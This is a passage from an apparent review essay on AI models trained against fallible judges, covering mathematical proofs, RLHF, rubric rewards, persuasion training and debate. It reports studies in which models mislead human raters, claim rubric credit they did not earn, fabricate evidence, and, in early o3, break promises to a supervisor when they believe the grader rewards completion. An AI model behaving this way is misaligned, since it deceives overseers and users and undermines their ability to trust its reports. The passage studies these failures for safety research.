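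The assessments varied in depth, and three of the ten chapters received only one. A reviewer of Chapter 1 recalculated a central constant but did not rederive all the estimates behind it. On Chapter 8, which proves an inequality about volumes, one reviewer asked for minor revisions and another for major ones, because several steps were too compressed to check. Sienicki and Sienicki classify the checking of that chapter as incomplete, though nobody has shown that the proof is wrong.

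In Chapter 6, the mistake was in the review. The Sienickis thought they had found an error, but the software that extracted text from the PDF had dropped a bar over a symbol, which turned the probability of failure into the probability of success. Their objection was plausible for the altered formula but did not apply to the original, so they withdrew it.

The Sienickis helped run the review project, so their audit isn't independent. They also warn that 18 documents shouldn't be counted as 18 independent reviewers. Some later research provides separate support. Chapter 7 shows that a standard problem about finding the nearest point in a regular grid is hard to solve even approximately, within a factor of n^(1/400), where n measures the size of the problem. Song has since reported that it is hard even within the much larger factor of about n^(1/8). If Song's result is valid and uses the same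 definitions, OpenAI's conclusion follows from it.

Because all ten results have Lean proofs, the audit is weak evidence about the 419 October results that don't. OpenAI may also have chosen to announce these ten partly because it could formalize them.

### Error rates in other mathematical papers

Papers by people contain errors too. In *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, describes a MathArena study of papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post work before peer review. The researchers had GPT-6.1 Sol extract each paper's main theorems and search for explicit counterexamples. The counterexamples were then verified and graded by severity.

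| Finding | January 2025 to July 2026 (656 papers) | August and September 2026 (137 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 36% | 61% |
| Literal gap, but clear intent | 28% | 22% |
| Error with a simple repair | 30% | 16% |
| Central claim needs reworking | 6% | 1.5% |

The 1.5% is two papers out of 137, but if the true rate had stayed at 6%, a sample of that size would contain two or fewer such papers only about 1% of the time. Gehrunger suggests that some authors now run an AI check before posting and fix what it finds. He adds that recent papers are more often partly AI-generated, and that models may be worse at finding errors in AI-generated arguments.

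OpenAI's first-day withdrawal rate of 0.4% is not directly comparable to MathArena's 6%. MathArena searched every paper in its sample in the same way, while OpenAI's figure counts only the problems that led to a withdrawal within a day. A search for counterexamples would also miss an invalid proof of a true theorem, which a sign error can produce.

The two sets of papers also differ. Computers had checked part of OpenAI's release, and some of its papers share the same errors. Recent arXiv papers aren't a purely human comparison group, since more than a quarter of those from August and September acknowledged using AI. A fairer test would run the same search on OpenAI's 419 results without Lean proofs and on human papers from before AI assistance became common, using a model from another company in case OpenAI's models tend to miss the same errors.

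### What the release means for the thesis

According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372. Suppose the model had written a complete-looking proof for every problem, and OpenAI had chosen which to publish using the invented judge from the earlier calculation, which accepts 90% of correct proofs and 5% of wrong ones. That judge would accept 372 proofs if only about 200 of the 4,000 were correct. It would accept 182 correct proofs and 190 wrong ones, so about half of the published results would be wrong.

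There is no published evidence of an error rate that high. If half the released results were wrong but the 42% with Lean proofs were all correct, nearly nine in ten of the rest would be wrong, and mathematicians would probably have noticed quickly. Either the model often admitted failure, OpenAI screened the proofs much more strictly than the hypothetical judge, or both. OpenAI didn't explain in its announcement how it chose which results to publish.

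A smaller problem is still possible. If a tenth of the 419 results without Lean proofs had serious errors, about 42 would be wrong, and readers could easily have missed most of them on the first day. The success of the Lean-checked results doesn't rule this out, because arguments that are easier to formalize may also be easier to get right. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got three of its ten proofs wrong in First Proof's October round, where OpenAI couldn't publish only the best results.

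Even with that uncertainty, the release counts against the strongest version of the thesis, that a fallible judge guarantees widespread bluffing. A strong enough system can produce mostly correct work even when its judges make mistakes. The release doesn't show that training on acceptance is safe, since OpenAI's announcement doesn't describe how it rewarded the model. An increase in ability could also hide a bias towards convincing errors, because a more capable model produces fewer wrong proofs for a judge to accept.

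### Whether Lean checked the right theorem

A Lean proof establishes the statement written in Lean, which may not be the theorem in the paper's title. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (Guu, 2026) gives a simple example. Suppose a library defines "IsPrime" to mean that a number is prime and greater than 3. Lean will correctly accept a proof that every IsPrime number leaves a remainder of 1 or 5 when divided by 6. A reader who trusts the name will think this is true of all primes, but it is false for 2 and 3.

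Bad definitions can also mislead experts. DeMillo and Lipton recall Euler's formula from 1750, which says that for any solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. But the result is 0 for a picture frame and 4 for a cube with a hollow inside. Euler's proof relied on an idea of a solid that left out such shapes, and mathematicians took about a century to find a definition that excluded them.

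The risk depends on how many definitions a reader has to trust. Guu points out that the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem needs only positive whole numbers, addition, powers and equality. One of OpenAI's October papers proves that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of primes, has no zeros in a certain region. The proof is 199 pages long, but the Lean statement of the result is nine lines and uses the standard library's definition of the function, so Leech and colleagues see little room for a misleading statement.

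Guu's own theorem is also short in Lean, but its terms come from two libraries that are too large to inspect quickly. Later updates to the libraries can change what the terms mean, so somebody has to keep checking them. Leech and colleagues wrote that, as of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in OpenAI's release matched the original problems. The 42% is therefore the share of results with a checked proof of a formal statement that may not match the original problem.

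The reasoning in the prose and the Lean code can differ too. In September, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Actu Alt Plus reports that Alexander Bastounis, Fabian Circelli and Anders Hansen compared the prose with the Lean code and found two mismatches. In one, an estimate needs m + 4 derivatives in the prose but m + 5 in the code. Lean therefore did not check exactly the argument in the prose, although the mismatches don't make the main theorem false.

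Bastounis and his colleagues also gave an AI system a false factorization to translate into Lean. The system corrected the mistake while translating, and Lean accepted the result. A developer who rewards prose proofs whenever their Lean translations pass could therefore reward a wrong proof that the translator has repaired, even if the formal checker is accurate.

### Judging statements instead of proofs

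Miranda (2026) argues in *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof* that judges should examine formal statements instead of grading proofs. A computer can check a proof written in Lean, while several human or model judges can all make the same mistake. But the computer can't decide whether the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. Miranda therefore thinks benchmarks such as QEDBench, which grade prose proofs, measure the wrong thing.

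This could save judges a lot of work. For the zeta function result, a judge would study nine lines and the definitions behind them instead of 199 pages. But the approach requires a formal proof, which 419 of the October results lacked. Miranda considers producing the proof the easier part once a faithful formal statement exists, but says models still mostly fail to write statements that cover everything they should.

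Miranda's proposal also still relies on a fallible judge during training. If the model writes the formal statement and a judge decides whether it is faithful, training may reward statements that look right but are easier to prove. Aletheia showed a similar tendency when it favoured the easiest reading of an ambiguous question. Developers could reduce this risk by having specialists write the formal statements before the model starts work.

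Lean can also fail. DeMillo and Lipton describe bugs that AI agents and other automated tools exposed in the summer of 2026. Lean accepted an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about a simple rule for generating sequences of whole numbers. Nanoda, a separate program for checking Lean proofs, missed the error too. In training, a model could learn to exploit even a rare bug. But developers can fix the bug and recheck every old proof, which is much harder with a human or model judge.

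DeMillo and Lipton's main objection is that "correctness is not comprehension". In 1979, with Alan Perlis, they argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process in which people read, criticize and reuse its proof. A verified proof that nobody can read provides only one bit of information, which is whether it was verified. DeMillo and Lipton think such a proof is effectively useless if a student can't learn a new idea from it. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman is also uneasy about relying on Lean. He believes results that Lean has verified, but calls doing so basically an appeal to authority.

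These are good reasons not to treat a verified proof as the end of mathematical work, but weaker reasons not to use Lean in training, where the developer needs only an accurate signal of whether a proof is correct. Mathematicians have also learned from some of OpenAI's proofs. Sienicki and Sienicki cite two papers that use the construction from Chapter 3 of the August results to produce new examples. However, people had prepared those manuscripts with the model's help, and the October release contained more than 70 times as many. Understanding also matters for Miranda's proposal, because somebody who understands a theorem is more likely to notice that its formal version is a different claim.

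### Using Lean to train judges of prose

Lean can also supply labels for training judges of prose proofs. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had a model write each step of a proof in both prose and Lean. The model did not see Lean's feedback, so it couldn't use it to fix mistakes. The researchers labelled every step before the first failure as correct and every step from there on as wrong. A second model tried to separate mathematical errors from problems with the Lean code. The final collection has 10,634 proofs and about 152,000 labelled steps.

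The "correct" labels were much more reliable than the "wrong" ones. Before the final filtering, Claude Opus 5 checked a sample and disputed the label on one of 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of 47 labelled wrong. The researchers then removed the kinds of failure that usually came from the Lean code. In the two largest remaining categories, Claude still considered 13 of 30 flagged steps sound. A judge trained on these labels might become too strict, which is less harmful than being too lenient.

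After training on these labels, a 4-billion-parameter judge labelled every step correctly in 75% of held-out proofs, up from 48%. The same amount of training on human-labelled solutions gave 60%. But the held-out labels came from the same process as the training labels, so the judge may have partly learned that process's mistakes.

Results on outside tests were more modest. The judge's balanced accuracy on a set of graded olympiad proofs rose from 54% to 66%, where guessing gives 50%. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 85% without this training. The human-labelled data worked better on another test, which measured how well a judge finds errors in solutions. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also had their judge choose among several attempts at olympiad problems, and it picked correct proofs more often than chance. This is a milder test than training a proof writer against the judge.

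## The same training pressure outside mathematics

Most tasks have nothing like Lean, so researchers who study bluffing outside mathematics need a substitute for ground truth. These substitutes vary a lot in quality, which affects what the studies can show.

### People judging answers and programs in 2024

The best-known early evidence is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the rewards usually come from a second model that imitates people's ratings. Wen and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem.

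People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could see the passage. For the programs, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes each and could write and run their own tests. An output counted as accepted if the person was more than 50% confident in it.

The researchers trained the reading model twice, once with a reward based on people's ratings of similar arguments and once with one based on general comparisons of chatbot answers. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. A pilot had shown that people mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

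| Task and source of reward | Rise in acceptance | People's error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, chatbot comparisons | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. In the first row, people ended up doing worse than chance. People tried at least as hard as before, since the readers used their full three minutes and the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training.

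After training, the wrong arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more convincing. The wrong programs were harder to read, so people relied more on their own tests, which these programs often passed. One such program passed every test written by the person judging it but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the full set, but programs like it often failed the first test people tried.

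The ground truth in this study was good. Three to five people without a time limit had settled the answer to each reading question, and a correct program had to pass 34 tests on average. The training was weaker. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward model for the reading task was given the question, the answers and the argument, but not the passage. They also found that the passages given to the policy were cut so short that about 86–88% of the examples didn't contain the information needed to answer.

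A reward model that isn't given the passage will accept right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate. In the earlier calculation, the ratio of those two rates determines how much selection helps, and here it would have been close to 1. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They say they are not questioning the general claim that optimizing for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people.

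The study therefore shows that a model can learn to fool people when its reward barely depends on the truth, but it is poor evidence that ordinary RLHF does this. The programming result also depends on an unusually narrow reward, which a program could earn while passing only two tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, in a smaller comparison, correctness improved and the false-positive rate rose much less.

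### Weak and strong judges in medicine and science

Many developers now use rubrics to reward open-ended answers, as QED-Nano's developers did for proofs. A rubric lists weighted criteria for one question. A model judge decides which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is their share of the total weight. The judge has all the information it needs to check most criteria, so the flaw in the reading experiment doesn't arise.

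Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions and, separately, on science questions. The training judge was either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. At regular points in training, a panel of three much stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same answers against the same rubrics. The panel's marks were not used in training.

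To measure hacking, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge credited at one checkpoint but not at the previous one, 25 training steps earlier. They calculated the weighted share of this new credit that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | New credit rejected, medicine | New credit rejected, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
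| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, much of the new credit was already unearned at the first measurement, and that share then grew. In the medical run, the panel's score peaked around step 250 of 475, while the training judge's score kept rising until, or almost until, the end. With the strong judge, the two scores rose together. A larger policy didn't help, since the rejected share also rose by about 25 points for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

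Some of that rise may come from chance variation in marking rather than new hacking. Any judge will mark a few borderline criteria differently from one checkpoint to the next. Once the policy stops improving, it earns little genuine new credit, so these chance differences make up more of the total. HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, provides stronger evidence. A different model marked the responses. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge kept its gain.

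The panel is a more trustworthy check on the weak judge than on the strong one. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the models with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field, using a measure on which perfect agreement scores 100. The panel members scored between 79 and 81. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 80 in both fields, and the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored 76 and 75. The panel was therefore closer to the experts than GPT-4o-mini was, but no closer than GPT-OSS-120B. When the panel and GPT-OSS-120B disagreed, either could have been wrong. The answers the experts marked came from older GPT-4 models, which had not been trained to satisfy these judges.

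### When the rubric leaves something out

A more accurate judge solved only part of the problem. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of questions when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the untrained model's answers on 78%. They rated the trained model's answers as more complete, but also as less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics was for including something and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content, so an answer could meet more of the criteria and still be worse.

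*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same reversal and tested possible causes. After rubric training, a 4-billion-parameter model's score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on and that training had not used. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the answer shouldn't bury the advice to see a doctor in a long text.

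The researchers attribute the loss to adding up points. Reminding a parent to give fluids is easy and can earn as much as correctly deciding whether the child needs urgent care, so a model can miss the important decision and make up the points elsewhere. When the researchers grouped the same criteria and gave points only to answers that met every criterion in a group, they recovered about a third of the loss. Making the answers 42% shorter recovered almost none of it. A fuller version of the grouping method brought the score to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's.

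QED-Nano's marking scheme for the sequence problem had a similar safeguard. For a medical answer, though, somebody has to decide which omissions matter enough to cancel the other points.

The physicians' criteria are a better stand-in for ground truth than the training rubric, but a language model decided whether the answers met them. As a check, two models from different developers compared answers without seeing any rubric. Both preferred the untrained model's medical answers, but one did so in 66% of comparisons and the other in 94%, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

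### Claiming to have met the rubric

In the medical examples, the trained models did at least provide much of the content they earned points for. The closest parallel to a bluffed proof is in *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which describes a model that learned to earn points by announcing content it had not provided.

One study compared ways to prepare a model for rubric training. In one method, the model first learned to imitate answers from a larger model that had seen the rubrics and been told to score as highly as possible. It then went through reinforcement learning with Qwen3-32B as the judge. On science questions, the model increasingly wrote that its answer was correct, well organized or complete, whether or not it was.

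One task was to derive a version of the Boltzmann distribution for a system with a minimum-separation rule. The model wrote that "the final Boltzmann distribution is derived", that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and that it met the rubric criteria. The judge gave the answer full marks, although it contained no derivation. A model prepared differently wrote out formulas for the same task and scored 0.648 out of 1.

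By step 600, a search for phrases of this kind flagged 75.2% of the model's answers. Wang and colleagues had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, with instructions to ignore such claims and quote the text that met each criterion. The average score for all answers fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

Unlike the reward model in the reading experiment, this judge could see the whole answer and only had to look for the derivation. Google DeepMind's mathematics policy exploited a similar weakness when it added an imaginary judge's approval to its solutions. Such claims also make the reward less informative. At step 600, the judge gave all eight attempts full marks on 41% of the prompts, so on those prompts the rubric score did not favor a real derivation over one that was only announced.

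Wang and colleagues also tried having the larger model write its answers without the instruction to maximize the score. The trained model then learned a different trick, writing instructions for an answer. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it wrote lines such as "Provide a quantitative example" without providing one, and scored 30 out of 30. By step 896, a rule for detecting outlines flagged 42.6% of its answers, and marking them again lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

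The problem almost disappeared when the model was prepared differently, by writing its own drafts and learning to match the larger model's probabilities for each next word. At step 600 of reinforcement learning with the same judge, the phrase search flagged only 1.7% of its answers, and re-marking lowered the average score only from 0.894 to 0.889. So a model trained against a weak judge won't necessarily exploit the weakness. Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger model's answers already contained some claims of this kind, which the first model copied and reinforcement learning then amplified through selection.

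The stand-in for ground truth was the training judge with stricter instructions. A program confirmed that each quotation appeared in the answer, but the judge still decided whether the quoted text met the criterion. Answers that the search didn't flag kept their original scores, so bluffs in other wording would have gone unnoticed. Readers can see that the example above is missing a derivation, but the figure of 0.404 is only as reliable as the judge's decisions.

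### When persuasion is the goal

All these developers wanted good answers, and persuasiveness was a side effect. Wei, Desai and colleagues rewarded persuasion directly in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026). They trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to act as prosecutor in cases based on historical trials at London's Old Bailey.

The prosecutor receives a list of evidence and makes three arguments. Another model plays a juror and gives a probability of conviction after each one. The reward is the total rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for following the format. The instructions tell the prosecutor to be honest, but the juror can't see the list, so it can't check what the prosecutor says.

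With a sceptical juror who started at 10%, training increased the average rise from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one, out of a possible 0.90. Wei and colleagues counted a claim as fabricated if nothing on the list supported it, and as a misrepresentation if it distorted something on the list. Both became much more common. Over 100 training steps, fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six.

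By then, nearly every case argued before the sceptical juror contained a fabrication, compared with 73% when the juror's probability started at 50%. The models also fabricated more when selling houses and giving nutrition advice, tasks they had not been trained on. Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger rises in the juror's probability, so fabrication wasn't the only way to win, but the reward didn't favour honest methods.

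To test whether the fabrications were lies or mistakes, the researchers showed the models their own fabricated claims and asked whether each was true according to the evidence. As training went on, the models became worse at recognizing the same fabrications. Liang and colleagues found that training shopping assistants for user satisfaction mainly weakened their tendency to report the facts. In this study, training also seems to have damaged the models' ability to tell fact from invention, at least on this kind of question.

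With extra training, the models regained the ability to identify fabrications and did so almost perfectly, but they still used nearly as many dishonest or coercive tactics as before. Listing the forbidden tactics in the prompt and giving the models examples of honest persuasion helped at first, but the effect faded once reinforcement learning began.

Changing the reward worked better. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 for each kind of forbidden tactic the model used in a case. The forbidden tactics included fabrication, misrepresentation and telling the juror what to believe. After 200 steps, the number of kinds per case had fallen by 57% for the smaller model and 55% for the larger one, but persuasiveness had improved by only about a quarter. When the models had first learned from honest examples by GPT-5.4-mini, their use of forbidden tactics fell by 72% and 60%, and their persuasiveness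 rose by 31% and 48%. The penalty reduced coercion more than it reduced false or distorted claims.

The list of evidence is a good standard for this purpose because it makes a fabrication easier to identify than it would be in an open debate. It can't show whether the defendant was guilty, but the study didn't require that. The count of forbidden tactics is less reliable, because the same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, played the juror, counted the tactics and decided when the penalty applied. The prosecutor was therefore trained against the same model that measured its improvement, and some of the fall in forbidden tactics could come from tactics that this model no longer recognizes. A count by a different model, or by people, would show how much of the improvement is real.

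### What OpenAI found in o3's training

A policy can learn to exploit a judge without representing the judge. In July 2026, OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research reported evidence of a more general behaviour, reward-seeking, in an early version of OpenAI's o3 model. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues call a model reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards (*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, OpenAI alignment blog, 2026). Their paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the details.

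Researchers changed a model's beliefs by training it further on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy was trained on documents stating that OpenAI's automatic grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. Another copy's documents stated the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain file-editing tool, which it needed to complete a programming task. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise, with about 300 trials behind each figure.

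| Version of the model | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

In one transcript, the late version noted that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run tests, made the promise and broke it. Højmark and colleagues picked this example by hand. A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences only by falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

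The late version of o3 broke its promise about as often before reading any of the documents as it did after reading those that said graders favour completion. The large change came from the documents that said the grader rewards honesty. The versions tested were intermediate ones from a training run focused on capabilities, without safety training, and not the o3 released to the public.

The late version mostly kept its promise when it believed that honesty would be rewarded. The same belief had much less effect on the early version, so the late version's honesty seems to depend more on the grader. The result may therefore be less encouraging than it looks. Højmark and colleagues warn that this kind of honesty may disappear when the model thinks nobody is checking.

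This study relied least on a proxy for ground truth, because the researchers only had to check whether the model used the tool after promising not to, without judging the quality of an answer. It is harder to tell whether the documents changed only what the researchers intended. To check their method, they applied it to models they had trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom a model had been trained to please, but on three of four tests the model trained to please users appeared slightly inclined to please the grader.

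Later versions of o3 might also simply have absorbed the documents better. To test for this, the researchers used harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. From the early to the late versions, the model increasingly followed the grader's preference over that of users or leadership. Its choices between users and leadership changed much less, which is hard to explain by better absorption alone. All the versions came from a single training run, so we can't tell from this study how common this development is.

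## Which findings carry over from proofs to other domains

Outside mathematics, researchers had to measure correctness with panels of models, physicians' criteria or lists of evidence. Proofs are easier to study because they combine five features, while other tasks have only some of them. A proof's validity doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Nearly everything a reader needs is on the page. If the proof is wrong, somebody can point to the step that fails. A computer can check a formal version if somebody writes one. People with different values have no reason to disagree about the result.

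| Task | True or false whatever people think | Evidence on the page | Errors have a location | Formal check | No dispute over values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
| Code | Mostly | Partly | Usually | Sometimes | Mostly |
| Summary | Partly | Yes, with the source | Partly | No | Partly |
| Scientific claim | Yes | No | Partly | Rarely | Mostly |
| Forecast | Yes, eventually | No | Rarely | No | Mostly |
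| Policy advice | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |

Proofs are rated "mostly" for evidence because they cite other work, and a citation can be false. In First Proof's June round, for example, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro gave a citation for a theorem it had invented.

Whether a program works is a matter of fact once somebody has specified what it should do, but specifications are often vague. A program's behaviour also depends on libraries and machines that its text doesn't show. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) point out in *Honesty Is a Race* that one failing input proves a program has a bug, but passing the tests doesn't prove it has none. A formal proof of correctness would prove that, if the formal specification matches what the user wanted.

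All the evidence for a summary is in the source document, so a reader can point to any sentence in the summary that the source doesn't support. This doesn't work for omissions, because no sentence in the summary contains them. Whether an omission matters also depends on what the reader needs the summary for.

Scientific claims are true or false independently of opinion, but the evidence is in laboratories and datasets, so a paper with invented data may have no visible error. A single forecast is even harder to fault. A forecast of a 70% chance of rain isn't wrong if the day stays dry, so only a long record shows whether a forecaster is reliable.

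Policy advice usually combines forecasts with a choice between goals. Advice to lower a speed limit might rest on an estimate of lives saved, which could be wrong, and on a view about how much delay those lives justify, which more evidence won't settle. A reader can still catch an invented statistic in such advice.

### Whether experts find the same errors

Some of these differences show up when several experts check the same text. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents a collection of long answers in which experts marked the errors. One part consists of 452 arguments by older GPT models about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language with a formal grammar. Two or three experts reviewed every sentence, and the researchers labelled a sentence ambiguous if only one expert objected to it. The share of ambiguous sentences was 16% for Lojban, 17% for contract law, 20%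 for surgery and 23% for the law of evidence.

Two reviewers disagreed about Lojban even though it has a formal grammar. One rejected both possible answers to 18 of the 48 questions because the answers broke a rule of sentence construction. The other replied that Lojban speakers disagree about whether breaking that kind of rule makes a sentence ungrammatical.

Recchia and colleagues also measured how well experts could judge the material and describe its errors. They used a language model to check whether an expert's description matched the reference description.

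| Material | Correct verdicts | Matching descriptions of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Lojban, by sentence | 92% | 87% |
| Surgery, by sentence | 91% | 85% |
| Law, by sentence | 90% | 59% |
| Explanations of whether a program works | 92% | 60% |
| Medical exam questions | 58% | 34% |

The legal experts were nearly as good as the others at spotting a bad sentence, but were much less likely to give the same reason. The medical figures are low partly because the researchers deliberately chose questions on which GPT-4 mostly disagreed with the answer key, and such questions are more likely to have a faulty key. They had already excluded 97 of the 319 questions because neither of the two clinicians reviewing each one had chosen the official answer. The clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each question.

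Programmers did worst on explanations that reached the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons. Their descriptions of the fault matched the reference only 26% of the time. Readers who see a wrong conclusion know to look for an error, but these explanations had correct conclusions. Recchia and colleagues add that the fault in some of them may have no single best description.

The dataset has no human result for mathematics to compare with these. On a set of problems from mathematics, physics and related fields, a model located the first error in flawed solutions 93% of the time, but it was also given the correct solutions.

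Giving the right verdict and finding the error are also separate skills for models. On hard science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude 3.7 Sonnet at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but much worse at identifying the flaw. Both models are now old, but the distinction matters for any judge whose verdicts are used as training rewards. If the judge rejects a wrong answer for an irrelevant reason, training may remove what the judge objected to and leave the real flaw.

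### For and against proofs as a testbed

Kenton and colleagues ultimately care about tasks such as summarizing long documents or the records of a coding agent's work, doing open-ended research, and weighing one value against another. None of these tasks has an answer key to check the judge against, so mathematics with a hidden key has to stand in for them.

Kenton and colleagues also list ways their experiment differs from the situation it models. Without an objective standard, a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a plausible or flattering one. Their judge and policy are similar models with similar training, while a person overseeing a superhuman system might make quite different kinds of mistakes. However, developers may use each generation of models to judge the next, in which case the similarity would be realistic.

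Another objection is that olympiad proofs aren't really hard to verify. A proof can run to several pages and take an expert a long time to grade, whereas a program can check a numerical answer instantly. But experts who take that time usually agree. The questions that worry people most about advanced AI include some that experts still disagree on after years of discussion, and some about how an AI agent will behave in the real world.

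A related argument is that training on proofs could teach a model something like an internal proof checker, because every valid proof has a formal version in principle. The model could then become very good at proofs without getting better at tasks that have no formal rules. Specialized systems have solved olympiad problems without being generally capable, which supports this argument.

This is a good reason not to infer general ability from success with proofs, but a weaker objection to using proofs to study judges. Formal verification doesn't help a judge who reads a prose proof if nobody has formalized it. And no internal checker reliably stops a model from bluffing, as GPT-5.5's proofs of false statements showed.

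### How debate could help a weak judge

If judges' errors are a general problem, a general remedy must let a judge reach correct verdicts on questions it can't answer alone. When Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018, they gave a theoretical argument that it could do this. They proved that a judge with limited time, watching two perfect debaters, can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe this class is far larger than the set of problems the judge could solve alone.

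The opponent narrows the disagreement until the judge can settle it. Suppose a claim rests on 1,024 steps. The opponent says which half contains a mistake, then which half of that half, and so on for ten rounds, until the judge has only one step to check.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One model writes a large change to a program, and another claims that a particular function returns the wrong value. The first model traces the function step by step. The second objects to a step that calls a library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the company runs a different version of the library. A person can look up the version without understanding the rest of the program.

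This works only if the honest debater can find the mistake, which the 2018 theorem guarantees by assuming debaters have unlimited computing power. It also matters whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) stress in *How to Avoid Debate* that lying may not be harder in every setting.

### An argument with one hidden error

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong but in which neither could find the error. They call this an obfuscated argument.

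Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large number that mathematicians can show has prime factors without finding them. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't say which without learning something about the factors. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge for long, because the honest debater could explain why factoring is so hard, but they found subtler versions for all the physics questions they were studying.

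In their recipe, the debater repeatedly chooses and asserts a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. If the answer is wrong, some of the claims will almost certainly be false, but the debater doesn't need to know which.

Suppose such an argument has 100 steps and fails if any of them is false. Exactly one is false, and nobody knows which. If the honest debater picks a step at random for the judge to check, the judge will find it true 99 times out of 100, so the check barely distinguishes this argument from a valid one of the same length. To have a 95% chance of finding the error, the judge would have to check 95 of the 100 steps, which removes most of the benefit of debate.

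A judge needs far fewer checks if the conclusion doesn't depend on every step. If the conclusion fails only when at least 20 of the 100 steps are false, checking 13 steps at random gives a 95% chance of finding an error. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust a large argument only if it is small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors. They believe many important decisions lack such an argument.

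When the checker is human, each additional check also gives a true claim another chance to be wrongly rejected, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes. If a person wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, a valid argument has a 77% chance of passing 13 checks but only a 15% chance of passing 95. The paper also describes a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdicts were unreliable.

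### Asking for probabilities instead of the error

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' prover-estimator debate changes the opponent's task. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the opponent, called the estimator, only gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks one claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The prover's reward for a correct objection depends on how far off the probability was.

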